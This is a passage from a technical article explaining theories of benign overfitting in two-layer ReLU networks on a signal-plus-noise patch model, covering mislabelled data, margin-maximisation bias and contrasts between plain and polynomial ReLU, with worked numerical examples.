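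The ratio also changes what a typical neuron looks like. Every neuron contains μ and a large set of training noise vectors in roughly the same proportion, so there are no separate signal and noise neurons, and the output doesn't come mostly from a few neurons as it does in the polynomial network. The network also always learns some signal, because γ reaches order n·SNR² regardless of the starting weights. In Cao and colleagues' noise theorem, by contrast, the upper bound on γ shrinks as the starting weights get smaller.

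### Why new data can come out right

Suppose that gradient descent has run for a while with equal weights g for all examples, and let c stand for the total push that one active patch has given a neuron. Ignoring its small starting weights, a neuron in the positive group is then

w ≈ c·(n/2)·μ + c·Σ_i ξ_i

where the sum runs over the n/4 or so positive examples whose noise patches activate the neuron. (Examples with the other label contribute little, since their push ends once the correlation turns negative.)

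On a car, the signal patch gives this neuron an inner product of c·(n/2)·‖μ‖². This is the same for training cars and new cars.

For a training car whose noise patch activates the neuron, the noise growth rate is about c·‖ξ_k‖², or cσ_p²d. The signal growth rate is (n/2)·SNR² times this.

The noise patch ξ of a new car overlaps with the stored noise vectors only by chance. Each product ⟨ξ_i, ξ⟩ has mean zero and a standard deviation of σ_p²√d, so n/4 of them add up to a standard deviation of only (√n/2)·σ_p²√d. The signal's share relative to the noise is now

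(n/2)·‖μ‖² / ((√n/2)·σ_p²√d) = √n·‖μ‖²/(σ_p²√d)

and the square of this ratio is n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d).

So the ratio of signal to noise is 2√(d/n) times larger on a new example than on a training example. The table shows this for n = 200, d = 40,000 and σ_p = 1.

| Length of μ | SNR | Signal ÷ noise on a training example | Signal ÷ noise on a new input | n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 13.9 | 192 |
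| 8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 4.5 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.08 |

With a signal of length 8, the noise patch accounts for most of the response to a training example, but on a new input the signal's contribution is 4.5 times as large as a typical noise contribution. With a signal of length 2, the noise contribution is usually larger than the signal's.

Part of the noise remains in the average however many neurons there are, because neurons in the same group have correlated responses to a new noise patch. Each neuron has stored about half of the group's training noise vectors, so about half of what one neuron has stored is also stored in any other neuron in the group.

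The break-even length of μ is σ_p·(d/n)^(1/4), or about 3.8 here. With a cubic activation, where the outcome of the race depends on n·SNR^q, μ needs a length of about 43. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because Cao and colleagues bound the loss on new data and Kou and colleagues bound the rate of wrong predictions, which can be low even when the loss is not. But they show that, in high dimension, a plain ReLU network can use signals far too weak to win that race. Halving the break-even length takes 16 times as many examples.

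### The theorem on both sides of the threshold

Kou and colleagues turn this estimate into a theorem for data in which a proportion p of both training and test labels is wrong. With high probability, gradient descent reduces the training loss to any chosen ε within about mn/(ηεσ_p²d) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The error on new data then depends on n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d).

- If this quantity is above a constant C_1, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C_2σ_p⁴d)).
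- If it is below another constant C_3, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

The first case is benign overfitting and the second is harmful. Both bounds still hold if training continues. The gap between the two cases is only a constant factor, while the corresponding theorems for polynomial ReLU also leave a gap of several logarithmic factors.

The training loss falls in both cases because the noise patches alone are enough to fit the training set. The proof follows the same plan as that of Cao and colleagues, who measured the distance to a set of target weights that fit the data through the signal. Kou and colleagues build their target from noise alone, adding to each neuron's starting weights a multiple of every training noise vector whose label matches the neuron's group. This target also fits the mislabelled examples, which a target made of μ could not.

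If the network gets the true class wrong with probability P, its test error against the given labels is p + (1 − 2p)·P. No network can avoid the first term, so the rest of the proof bounds P. When the signal is strong enough, the network gets a car wrong only if the negative group's response to the new noise patch exceeds the signal's contribution. The chance of this falls exponentially with the square of the ratio derived above, which gives the exponential term in the theorem.

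The proof of the harmful case is less obvious because it has to show that the new noise overturns the signal. It uses a small vector v, a multiple of the sum of the noise vectors from all training examples labeled +1. Adding v to a noise patch makes it slightly more similar to everything the positive neurons have stored. Kou and colleagues show that, for any noise patch ξ, the noise response is larger than the signal's contribution on at least one of the four patches ξ, ξ + v, −ξ and −ξ + v.

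The length of v needed for this is of order σ_p·√(n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d)), so below the threshold it is at most 0.06σ_p. Shifting a Gaussian noise patch by so little changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03. Since one of the four patches always has a large noise response, an ordinary noise patch must have one with probability at least 0.22. The noise is independent of the class, so a response this large points to the wrong class half the time. P is therefore at least 0.11, and the test error is at least p + 0.1 when p is small.

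The ratio of γ to the noise coefficients is the same on both sides of the threshold. The network learns the signal and the noise in either case, whereas in the race it switches from learning the signal to learning the noise. The threshold is the point where the amount of signal it has learned is too small to stand out from the response to new noise.

The benign case also has an upper limit on the signal. The theorem requires d to exceed n‖μ‖²/σ_p² by a logarithmic factor, which keeps n·SNR² small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ‖μ‖²/σ_p² must therefore lie between √(d/n) and d/n. For n = 200 and d = 40,000, the signal length must be between about 3.8σ_p and 14σ_p. When all labels are correct, a longer signal should only make the task easier, so the upper limit seems to be needed only for the proof. It does affect how training proceeds when some examples are mislabelled.

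### Why mislabelled examples do not reverse the signal

A mislabelled example pushes the signal coefficient the wrong way. A cat labelled as a car has the signal patch −μ and the label +1, so gradient descent reduces its loss by moving neurons towards classifying −μ as a car. These wrong labels stay fixed in the training set, unlike the label noise that *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (2025) adds on purpose.

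For a single neuron, the update of the signal coefficient becomes

γ ← γ + (η/nm)·‖μ‖²·(Σ_correct g_i − Σ_wrong g_i)

where both sums run over the examples whose signal patch activates the neuron. If all the weights are equal, the bracket is (1 − 2p) times what it would be without mistakes. With 10% of labels wrong, γ grows at 80% of its normal speed, and n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) in the estimate above shrinks by a factor of 0.64.

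The weights may not stay equal, however. Suppose 90 correctly labelled examples activate the neuron and the network has fitted them well, so each has a weight of 0.01. If the 10 mislabelled ones still have a weight of 0.9 each, the bracket is 0.9 − 9, so γ falls and the mislabelled examples would undo what the network had learned about the signal.

Kou and colleagues rule this out by showing that the network fits all examples at about the same pace. When n·SNR² is small, the signal contributes little to the output on a training example. The margin y_i f(x_i), which determines g_i, is then close to the average noise coefficient of example i over the neurons in its group. A mislabelled example has a noise patch like any other, so its margin can grow just as fast.

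Chance differences between examples also correct themselves. If example i's noise coefficients get ahead of example k's, its weight g_i shrinks, which slows their growth. Example i's noise patch may activate more neurons than example k's, but this speeds its growth by at most a factor of 2.5, because every noise patch activates at least 0.4m of the m neurons in its group. Once the lead in noise coefficients passes about 2.9, g_i is at most 0.31 times g_k. Since 2.5 × 0.31 is less than 1, example k then gains faster and the lead shrinks. The idea of bounding the ratio of the weights comes from Chatterji and Long's work on linear classifiers. Later proofs for neural networks relied on a smooth activation. Plain ReLU is not smooth, so Kou and colleagues track the noise coefficients directly.

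Therefore, no two margins ever differ by more than 5, and no two weights by more than a factor of e⁵, about 148. This also completes the argument that active neurons stay active, because g_max is at most e⁵ times g_i.

These constants make the proven result narrow. The correctly labelled examples must outweigh the mislabelled ones even when each mislabelled one counts 148 times as much, so the proof requires p below 1/(2(1 + e⁵)), or about one wrong label in 300. The argument about active neurons requires d to exceed 32·e¹⁰·n², times a logarithm, which is already more than 280 million for n = 20. Requiring d of order n² is a far weaker condition than the m⁴n⁴ that Cao and colleagues need for q = 3, but neither theorem covers data of ordinary size.

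### The simulation

Kou and colleagues tested the prediction on much smaller problems. They used 20 training examples, 10 neurons in each group, σ_p = 1 and a 10% chance of flipping each label. They varied the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the length of μ from 1 to 11. For each combination, they trained the network from PyTorch's default starting weights for 100 steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1. They then measured the error on 1,000 new examples.

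The training loss fell below 0.01 for every network, so they had all fitted their training sets, including the wrong labels. The test error still varied widely, and a heat map shows that it was low where the signal was long and the dimension small, and high where the signal was short and the dimension large. A second version of the map splits the results at an error of 0.2, twice the unavoidable error, to make the boundary visible.

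According to the theorem, this boundary should follow a line of constant ‖μ‖⁴/d. The required signal length would then grow by a factor of 11^(1/4), or about 1.8, from the smallest dimension to the largest. If the boundary followed a line of constant SNR instead, the length would grow by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. Kou and colleagues do not fit an exponent to the boundary, so their simulation is stronger evidence that the two regions exist than that the boundary between them follows the theorem's exact formula.

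The simulation is useful mainly because it is so far outside the conditions of the proof. Its flip rate is about 30 times the limit, and its dimensions are at least 250,000 times smaller than required. The theorem also requires n·SNR² to be small, but it reaches 24 at one corner of the grid. Benign overfitting still appears, which suggests that the mechanism doesn't depend on the extreme constants.

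They also tracked the largest and smallest margins with the settings of the run described earlier, d = 100 and a signal of length 5, and the difference stayed below 6. This agrees with the claim that margins stay close together, but it does not by itself guarantee that γ keeps growing. A difference of 6 allows one example to have about 400 times the weight of another, and a tenth of the examples could then outweigh the rest. The earlier run's final test error of 0.1 is better evidence, because the network could not have reached it if the mislabelled examples had reversed the signal.

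### A stronger signal: correct labels first, wrong labels later

In that run, n·SNR² was 5. At that value, the signal contributes as much to the training outputs as the noise does, and the assumption behind the balanced weights fails. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses plain ReLU networks in this setting, where n·SNR² is of constant order. It allows constant flip rates below one half, which may differ between the two classes.

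Here γ is the signal coefficient and ρ_i is the noise coefficient for example i, each averaged over the relevant neurons. Up to small errors, a correctly labelled example has margin γ + ρ_i, because its signal and its memorised noise both support the given label. A mislabelled example has margin ρ_i − γ, because its signal supports the true class instead. When γ is tiny, as in the setting of Kou and colleagues, the two margins are nearly equal. When γ is comparable to ρ_i, the correctly labelled examples have margins larger by about 2γ.

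Training then has two stages. In the first, no coefficient is large yet, so all the weights g_i stay above a constant and the signal and noise coefficients grow at steady rates. After on the order of nm/(ησ_p²d) steps, every signal coefficient exceeds every noise coefficient. The network now assigns every training example to its true class, including those with wrong labels.

In the second stage, the correctly labelled examples have little loss left and their weights fall. The mislabelled examples keep large weights, so their noise coefficients continue to grow. Because the training loss goes to zero, the noise coefficient must eventually overtake the signal coefficient on mislabelled examples that make up a constant fraction of the training set. The network then gives those examples their wrong labels.

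The mislabelled examples can also reduce γ during this stage, which the balance argument ruled out for weaker signals. But as γ falls, the margins of the correctly labelled examples shrink and their weights rise again, while the margins of the mislabelled examples grow and their weights fall. The proof uses this feedback to show that γ never falls to zero.

An earlier paper, *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin, 2023), describes a similar order of learning outside the patch model. It shows that, early in training, gradient descent on partly mislabelled data makes the same update as on correctly labelled data, but with a smaller learning rate. The factor 1 − 2p shrinks the update of γ in the same way. The paper also finds that the dominance of the correct labels fades later, after which the network fits the wrong ones and its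 test performance gets worse.

The two stages explain why early stopping and discarding high-loss examples can both work as remedies for wrong labels. At the end of the first stage, the test error in the 2025 analysis, measured against the true class, is at most exp(−d/(C′n)) for a constant C′, which is tiny when d is much larger than n. Also at that point, every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most log 2 and every mislabelled one has a loss of at least log 2, so the loss separates them perfectly. With the weaker signals that Kou and colleagues study, the network fits both kinds of example at a similar pace, so we should not expect to be able to identify the wrong labels from the loss.

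*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* includes a simulation with 100 training examples, d = 2,000, σ_p = 1, a signal of length 20 and a label flip rate of 10%, which gives n·SNR² = 20. The largest signal coefficient leads at first, but the noise coefficients of the mislabelled examples overtake it within the 200 training steps. The fraction of mislabelled examples for which the network predicts the wrong label falls to zero, then rises. Without flipped labels, the signal coefficient stays ahead throughout.

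A similar pattern appears when a VGG network, an older type of deep convolutional network, learns to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 20% of the labels flipped. The network's agreement with the wrong labels first falls and then rises to 100%. Test accuracy is lower throughout training than it is without flipped labels, so the memorisation in the second stage can't be the whole reason.

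The theorem's final claim is that the second stage harms generalisation, with a test error, again measured against the true class, of at least half the smaller flip rate. This does not contradict benign overfitting, because the test inputs in this analysis do not have fresh noise patches. Each contains the noise vector of a randomly chosen training example plus new Gaussian noise. The paper presents this as a model of spurious features, which occur in both training and test data without determining the label. In the earlier picture, the hedge from a mislabelled training photograph appears again in a new one, and the network has memorised the wrong label for that hedge.

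With entirely fresh noise, by contrast, the estimate from Kou and colleagues' setting suggests that the signal should far outweigh the response to a new noise patch, as long as γ stays at a constant size in the second stage. The quantity n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) equals (n·SNR²)²·(d/n). When n·SNR² is constant, this is of order d/n, which is at least of order n because the analysis requires d to be at least of order n². The simulated run with n·SNR² = 5 is consistent with this, since its network had learned the wrong labels and still made almost no avoidable errors on fresh data.

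## The third explanation: the solution with the largest margin uses the signal

The first two explanations follow the weights step by step. The third looks at where training ends. Many different weights fit the training set, and if gradient descent always moves toward a particular kind, we may be able to work out how much signal the network uses without tracking each step. Theorists call such a tendency an implicit bias when no term in the loss imposes it.

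### What gradient descent converges to

The margin of a training example is y_i f(x_i), and the margin of a training set is the smallest of these values. Doubling all the weights of a plain ReLU network doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so only the normalised margin is informative. This is the margin divided by the total length of the weights, ‖W‖, or by ‖W‖^q for polynomial ReLU. Finding the largest normalised margin is equivalent to the following problem:

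make ‖W‖² as small as possible, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, connected this problem to training. Their theorem covers networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. This includes the patch network with plain or polynomial ReLU, but not with Allen-Zhu and Li's smoothed ReLU, which is a power function near zero and linear further out.

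The theorem applies to gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, once the network classifies every training example correctly. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) starts from an average logistic loss below (log 2)/n, which guarantees this. From then on, the weights grow without limit, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls, and any direction that the weights keep returning to is a stationary point of the margin problem. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that the weights settle on a single direction.

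A stationary point, also called a KKT point after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, satisfies two conditions besides the margin constraints:

- The weights are a sum over training examples of λ_i times the gradient of y_i f(x_i), with no λ_i negative.
- λ_i is zero for every example whose margin is larger than 1.

Training leads to the solution with the largest margin because the weight g_i of a well-fitted example is about exp(−y_i f(x_i)). If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, g_i is about 7 times as large for the first as for the second. If the weights of a plain ReLU network double, the margins become 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to about 55. As the network's weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to supply almost all of the gradient, and the network's weights become a combination of those examples' gradients.

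A linear rule's only stationary point is the solution with the largest margin, but a ReLU network can have stationary points with smaller margins.

### Sharing the margin between signal and noise

Take a linear rule that applies the same weight vector w to both patches and adds the results. The margin of example i is

y_i f(x_i) = ⟨w, μ⟩ + y_i⟨w, ξ_i⟩

Write a for the first term, which is the same for every example, and b_i for the second. To keep the calculation short, suppose that the noise vectors are perpendicular to μ and to each other and that each has squared length σ_p²d. The shortest w with these values is

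w = a·μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i b_i y_i ξ_i/(σ_p²d)

and its squared length is a²/‖μ‖² + Σ_i b_i²/(σ_p²d). By symmetry, all b_i equal some b, and the constraint becomes a + b = 1. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

a/b = n‖μ‖²/(σ_p²d) = n·SNR²

So the signal contributes n·SNR² times as much to the margin as the noise does. One multiple of μ raises the margin of all n examples, while raising it through the noise requires a separate multiple of ξ_i for each example.

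In the earlier example, with n = 200, d = 40,000, σ_p = 1 and μ of length 8, n·SNR² is 0.32 and the signal supplies 24% of the margin. A rule that used only the signal would need a squared length of 0.0156 (1/64), and one that used only the noise would need 0.005. The best mixture needs 0.0038. Splitting the margin always gives a smaller squared length than relying on one source, because the squared length grows with the square of each part. With μ of length 60, the signal's share rises to 95%.

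Gradient descent on the plain ReLU network also produces signal and noise parts of the output in the ratio n·SNR² to 1. In a single neuron, the signal coefficient was (n/2)·SNR² times the noise coefficient of an example that activates it. All neurons in the group come to respond to the signal, but only about half respond to any given noise patch, so averaging over the group halves the noise contribution and doubles the ratio. This calculation assumes equal example weights, and Kou and colleagues prove the ratio only up to constants.

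The two calculations agree because the stationarity condition has the same form as the gradient descent update, with λ_i in place of the total push from example i over training. If all examples push equally, both calculations add up the same vectors.

Mislabelled examples fit into the calculation as well. If a fraction p of the labels is wrong, the signal contributes a to the margin of a correctly labelled example and −a to that of a mislabelled one, so their noise patches must contribute 1 − a and 1 + a. Minimising the length again gives

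a = (1 − 2p)·n·SNR²/(1 + n·SNR²)

With 10% wrong labels and μ of length 60, a is 0.76. A fresh noise patch contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the signal's contribution is about 18 times that. This μ is far longer than the limit of about 14 in Kou and colleagues' theorem. For a linear rule, at least, a strong signal doesn't make fitting wrong labels harmful, which supports the suspicion that only the proof requires their upper limit.

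### When the best solution is nearly an average

Real noise vectors are not exactly perpendicular. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, treat data that are nearly orthogonal, in the sense that every squared length ‖x_i‖² is larger than n times the largest inner product between two different examples, by some factor r. (If the lengths of the examples differ, the condition is stricter.) They show that the linear rule with the largest margin then has the form

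w = Σ_i s_i y_i x_i

where all the s_i are positive and close to each other. For examples of equal length, the largest s_i exceeds the smallest by a factor of at most 1 + 2/(r − 2), which is 3 at r = 3 and about 1.02 at r = 100. The reason is that the margin of example i under this rule is s_i‖x_i‖² plus small cross terms. If every margin must be 1, every s_i must be close to 1/‖x_i‖².

So the solution is nearly an average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. In the patch model, adding the two patches gives x_i = y_iμ + ξ_i, so the sum of y_i x_i is nμ + Σ_i y_i ξ_i. The signal is added n times, while the noise vectors point in unrelated directions.

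The 2023 paper's result for networks uses leaky ReLU, which has a small slope κ for negative inputs, where plain ReLU has slope zero. *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) showed that if r is at least 3/κ³, the network's margin problem has only one stationary point, which is the global optimum. At that point, all positive neurons are identical, as are all negative ones, and the network classifies inputs exactly as a linear rule would. The 2023 paper shows that this linear rule is again a weighted sum of the examples, with weights that differ by a factor of at most roughly 1/κ².

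Benign overfitting then follows from the form of the solution, with no need to track training. For data in k nearly orthogonal clusters with unit noise, each cluster with its own mean and label, Frei and colleagues prove that the test error is at most

p + exp(−n·‖μ‖⁴/(C·k²·d))

where μ is the shortest cluster mean and C is a constant. For a fixed number of clusters, this is the same quantity, n‖μ‖⁴/d, that Kou and colleagues found by following gradient descent. The k² appears because only about n/k examples share each mean.

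They also study data in which the sign of one high-variance coordinate decides the label. If that coordinate has variance d^0.75 and the others have variance 1, the avoidable error shrinks only like d^(−1/4), up to logarithms. An exponential bound is impossible here because some inputs have a signal so close to zero that even a little noise can outweigh it.

The conditions are demanding. For the linear result with r = 3 and n = 200, the dimension must be about six million, because the largest chance inner product among some 20,000 pairs of examples is about 4√d. The shared signal also makes two cars less orthogonal by adding ‖μ‖² to their inner product, so the condition requires n·SNR² to be below about 1/3. The network result allows a fraction of wrong labels up to 0.49κ², which is 12% at κ = 0.5 and half a percent at κ = 0.1. It gives no guarantee at κ = 0, which is plain ReLU.

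*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) analyses plain ReLU on nearly orthogonal data, with ordinary gradient descent steps. It shows that the normalised margins of all training examples become equal. It also bounds the stable rank of each group's weights, which measures roughly how many independent directions the neurons use. The stable rank converges to 1 for leaky ReLU, so the neurons in a group become copies of each other, and to about 2 for plain ReLU on exactly orthogonal data.

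The difference comes from the flat part of the activation. A leaky ReLU neuron gets a nonzero gradient from every example and eventually stores all of them. A plain ReLU neuron stores only the examples that activated it at the start, about half of those in its group, so the neurons don't become copies of each other.

### Small neurons turn before they grow

The margin theorems describe the end of training, but neurons in small networks often settle into their directions near the beginning. Suppose we train both layers, and each neuron's output weight has the same size as the length of its input weight vector. The gradient for the weight vector is then proportional to that length, so the neuron's direction changes at a speed that doesn't depend on the length, while the length grows exponentially from a tiny starting value. If the initial weights have size ε, the neurons stay small for a time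 of order log(1/ε), which is long enough for them to turn towards a few directions before they grow large, a process called early alignment.

While the output is still close to zero, a positive neuron turns towards the sum of y_i x_i over the examples that activate it. In the patch model, this sum is the same combination of (n/2)·μ and about n/4 noise vectors that a neuron stores in the second explanation. Its signal part is √n·SNR times as long as its noise part, so the first direction the neuron turns towards already has the ratio that the margin problem imposes at the end.

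*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) connects the two phases in one proof. It assumes that the inner product of any two examples is positive if they share a class and negative if they don't. Early alignment then makes each neuron respond to only one class, and in the late phase the neurons of each class converge to the direction with the largest margin for that class alone. When the patches of each example are added together, the assumption holds only if the signal outweighs every chance overlap between noise vectors. With n = 200 and d = 40,000, μ would need a length of nearly 30, so the theorem covers strong signals but not the weak ones in Kou and colleagues' setting.

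With exactly orthogonal inputs there is no shared signal, so the network can only memorise. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes this case completely for regression with squared loss, in the limit of vanishing initial weights. Each small neuron turns towards the sum of the unfitted examples that activate it and have the matching sign. One neuron then grows suddenly and fits all of these examples, and the remaining neurons turn towards the examples that are still unfitted. The loss stays flat for long periods between sudden drops. In a run with six neurons and 64 examples, the drops came at the times Town and colleagues had computed without training the network.

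Fitting several examples with the same neuron keeps the weights small. If each target is 1 and each example has length 1, a single neuron that fits k orthogonal examples needs a squared weight norm of 2√k, while k separate neurons need 2k. The smallest possible squared norm for n examples is therefore of order √n. Gradient flow doesn't reach this minimum unless the network is exponentially wide, because no neuron is likely to be active on all the examples. But Town and colleagues prove that gradient flow comes within a constant factor of the minimum once the number of neurons is at least of order log n. Roughly, this is because if each new neuron fits half of the remaining examples, the squared norms scale as √(n/2), √(n/4), √(n/8) and so on, which add up to about 2.4√n.

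The network thus pools examples even when they have nothing in common. When they share a signal, pooling adds it up.

Gradient descent also misses the smallest solution when the data are random rather than exactly orthogonal. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies regression with one or two ReLU neurons. It finds that if the noise has unit variance in every direction, the final weights lie at a distance of order √(n/d) from the shortest weights that minimise the loss. The paper describes the two solutions as very close, but if the targets have constant size, the shortest weights also have a length of order √(n/d), so the gap may not be small relative to them.

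### Whether training gets that far

Convergence in direction is very slow. The weights of a plain ReLU network grow like log t after t steps, and Kou, Chen and Gu show that the stable rank of a leaky ReLU network approaches 1 with an error of at most order 1/log t. At that rate, the error at 10,000 steps would not halve until step 100 million. In a 2019 experiment on handwritten digits, Lyu and Li found that the normalised margin was still rising after 10,000 passes through the data. It had reached about 0.00018, compared with 0.0012 when they kept raising the learning rate as the loss fell.

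However, explaining why the network learns signal rather than noise may not require the limit. In the linear calculation with correct labels, gradient descent from zero weights has exactly the right direction after one step, because all examples start with the same weight g_i and symmetry keeps them equal. For networks, Frei and colleagues (2022) prove that one step from small initial weights reduces the stable rank from the order of the number of neurons or dimensions to a constant, although only for a smoothed leaky ReLU. In Kou and colleagues' patch network, the ratio of signal to noise stays within constant factors throughout training.

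This answer weakens the claim that gradient descent learns the signal because it converges to the solution with the largest margin. If the ratio is right from the beginning of training, the margin problem describes what gradient descent does, but slow drift towards a larger margin doesn't cause it.

### Stationary points that do not have the largest margin

*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) raises a more serious difficulty. It constructs a data set on which gradient flow, with constant probability over the random starting weights, takes a two-layer ReLU network to a stationary point of the margin problem that is not even a local optimum. Some of the paper's positive results require every training example to give every neuron a nonzero input. The paper also shows that these results fail when a network applies the same weights in several places,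 as the patch network does.

The plain ReLU patch network illustrates the problem when the noise vectors are again exactly orthogonal. Each neuron stores half of its group's noise vectors. As the neuron grows, its correlation with the other half goes to zero relative to its length. This satisfies the stationarity conditions, because the slope of ReLU at zero can be taken as zero. But adding a small amount of a missing noise vector to a neuron would raise that example's margin in proportion to the amount, while the squared length would rise only with the square of the amount. The margin could therefore be larger, but gradient descent never makes this change because a neuron gets no gradient from noise vectors on which it is inactive.

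If every neuron stored all of its group's noise vectors, the network could reach the same margins with smaller weights. With μ of length 8 in the earlier example, the squared norm of the weights would fall by a factor of 1.76, and the signal's contribution would be 0.16 times that of the noise instead of 0.32 times. So gradient descent ends with a smaller margin relative to its weight norm than it could have, and uses the signal more than this alternative solution would.

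For plain ReLU this changes the ratio by only a factor of two. With polynomial ReLU, training can reach a solution entirely different from the one with the largest margin. A network that fits the data through the signal alone, with one neuron for each class, needs a correlation of the same size to produce a margin of 1 as a network that fits it through the noise alone. Their squared norms are therefore in the ratio 2/‖μ‖² to n/(σ_p²d), and the signal network has the larger normalised margin whenever n·SNR² is above 2. But whether training learns the signal or the noise faster depends on n·SNR^q, which is smaller than n·SNR² when the SNR is below 1.

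With n = 200, q = 3 and an SNR of 0.15, the signal network needs a squared norm 2.25 times smaller, yet the noise correlations become large in about a third of the time that the signal correlation needs. The network that memorises the noise is also a stationary point, since a neuron with no μ component has zero slope on the signal patch. Cao and colleagues' theorem for weak signals covers this situation when n and d are large enough. For example, if the SNR is n^(−0.4), n·SNR² grows with n while n·SNR³ shrinks. The solution that uses the signal then has the larger margin, but gradient descent fits the training set through the noise because the noise correlations become large first.

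### Inputs without patches

Most of these theorems concern networks that receive each input as a single vector rather than as separate patches. For a linear rule this makes no difference, because applying w to two patches and adding the results is the same as applying it to their sum. But if a ReLU neuron receives yμ + ξ as one input, a strongly negative correlation with the noise switches it off, so it doesn't respond to the signal either. When the patches are separate, the neuron can respond to the signal whatever the noise patch contains.

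The margin results therefore don't automatically apply to the patch network. Kou and colleagues analysed that network directly, without a margin theorem, and found the same threshold for benign overfitting, which is the best evidence that the conclusion of the margin results holds there too.

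## Whether the noise is left unlearned or learned without harm

The explanations differ most clearly on what happens to the noise in a network that predicts well. In the race explanation, the noise coefficients hardly move, whereas in the plain ReLU network they reach constant size and the network still predicts well.

| When the network predicts well | Polynomial ReLU, q > 2 | Plain ReLU |
|---|---|---|
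| Best neuron | Large signal correlation, noise near its starting size | Much like the others |
| Typical neuron | Contributes little | Holds μ and about n/4 noise vectors in a fixed proportion |
| Noise coefficients | At most of order σ_0σ_p√d | At least 2 wherever the patch activated the neuron at the start |
| Training loss | Goes to zero | Goes to zero |
| Guarantee on new data | Test loss at most 6ε + exp(−n²) | Test error at most p plus an exponentially small term |

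Suppose each group has 20 neurons and q = 3. The best neuron's signal correlation starts about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, and a typical positive one starts about 0.7 above. By the time the best one reaches 1, the typical one has grown by only a little over 50%. If the network learns the noise instead, each noise patch is learned mainly by the neuron that happened to respond to it most. Each of the 20 neurons then stores the noise patches of roughly five of about 100 cars, whereas every neuron in a plain ReLU network stores about 50.

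### One data set, several activations

The weakest signal in the race example has length 20, with n = 200, d = 40,000 and σ_p = 1, so the SNR is 0.1. With q = 3, the noise correlations become large in a tenth of the time the signal needs, so the network should do no better than guessing on new inputs. For plain ReLU, the deciding quantity n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) is 800. Its square root is about 28, so the signal contributes about 28 times as much to the output on a new input as the noise typically does, and the network should almost always be right.

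At this SNR the signal and noise rates are equal, so the correlations differ only in their starting values. With σ_0 = 0.0001, the signal correlation starts at 0.002 and the noise correlation at 0.02. The outcome depends only on how the slope affects this tenfold difference.

| Power q | First-step growth, signal ÷ noise | Signal correlation when the noise reaches 1 | Break-even length of μ |
|---|---|---|---|
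| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0022 | 43 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.0020 | 63 |

(The break-even length for q = 1 concerns the response to new data, and the others compare growth rates or arrival times. At q = 2 the figure ignores the noise's head start, which matters only logarithmically.)

The cubic activation suppresses whichever direction has the smaller correlation. Here that is the signal, whose correlation grows a hundredth as much as the noise's at the first step and falls further behind after that. With plain ReLU, both correlations grow by the same amount, so neither direction is suppressed.

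A network can fail to learn the signal even when its activation is linear above a threshold. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) studies gradient descent with random noise added to protect privacy, using an activation much like Allen-Zhu and Li's smoothed ReLU. In its analysis of the case where the network learns the noise patches instead of the signal, the noise correlations pass the threshold and grow to constant size, while every neuron's signal correlation stays near its starting value.

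For n = 200 and d = 40,000, the plain and cubic networks should therefore differ for any signal length between about 4 and 43. The range widens as d grows, and at d = 4 million it runs from about 12 to 430.

### Activation or measurement

These figures drop constants and logarithms, and the dimension in the example is too small for either theorem.

However, the disagreement remains in the limit where both theorems hold. Let all labels be correct, d grow like n⁵, the signal length grow like σ_p·n^1.5, and m grow only as a power of log n. Then n·SNR³ shrinks like 1/n², while n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) grows like n². For large n, the cubic network ends with a constant test loss, while the plain network has a test error exponentially small in n².

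The conditions under which the two papers prove success never overlap. Kou and colleagues' conditions keep n·SNR² below a small constant, and n·SNR^q is smaller still when q is above 2, so the polynomial network would learn the noise on any data set that meets those conditions.

Part of the contrast arises because Cao and colleagues measure test loss, while Kou and colleagues measure test error. Error is the natural choice with flipped labels, because a confident network has a large loss on every mislabelled test example even if no classifier could make fewer errors.

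Even when all labels are correct, a network that rarely misclassifies new inputs can have a much higher test loss than training loss. A signal of length 8 supplies about 24% of the training margin. If the training loss is 0.0001, the margin is about 9.2, of which 2.2 carries over to a new input. The test loss is then about 0.1, a thousand times the training loss.

In the main example, though, the choice of measure doesn't matter. At the same training loss, the plain network should have a test loss of about 0.002. The cubic network's output on a new input is close to zero, so its loss is about 0.69. The sign of that output is also close to random, because the starting weights respond about nine times as strongly to fresh noise as to the signal, and cubing raises that ratio to several hundred.

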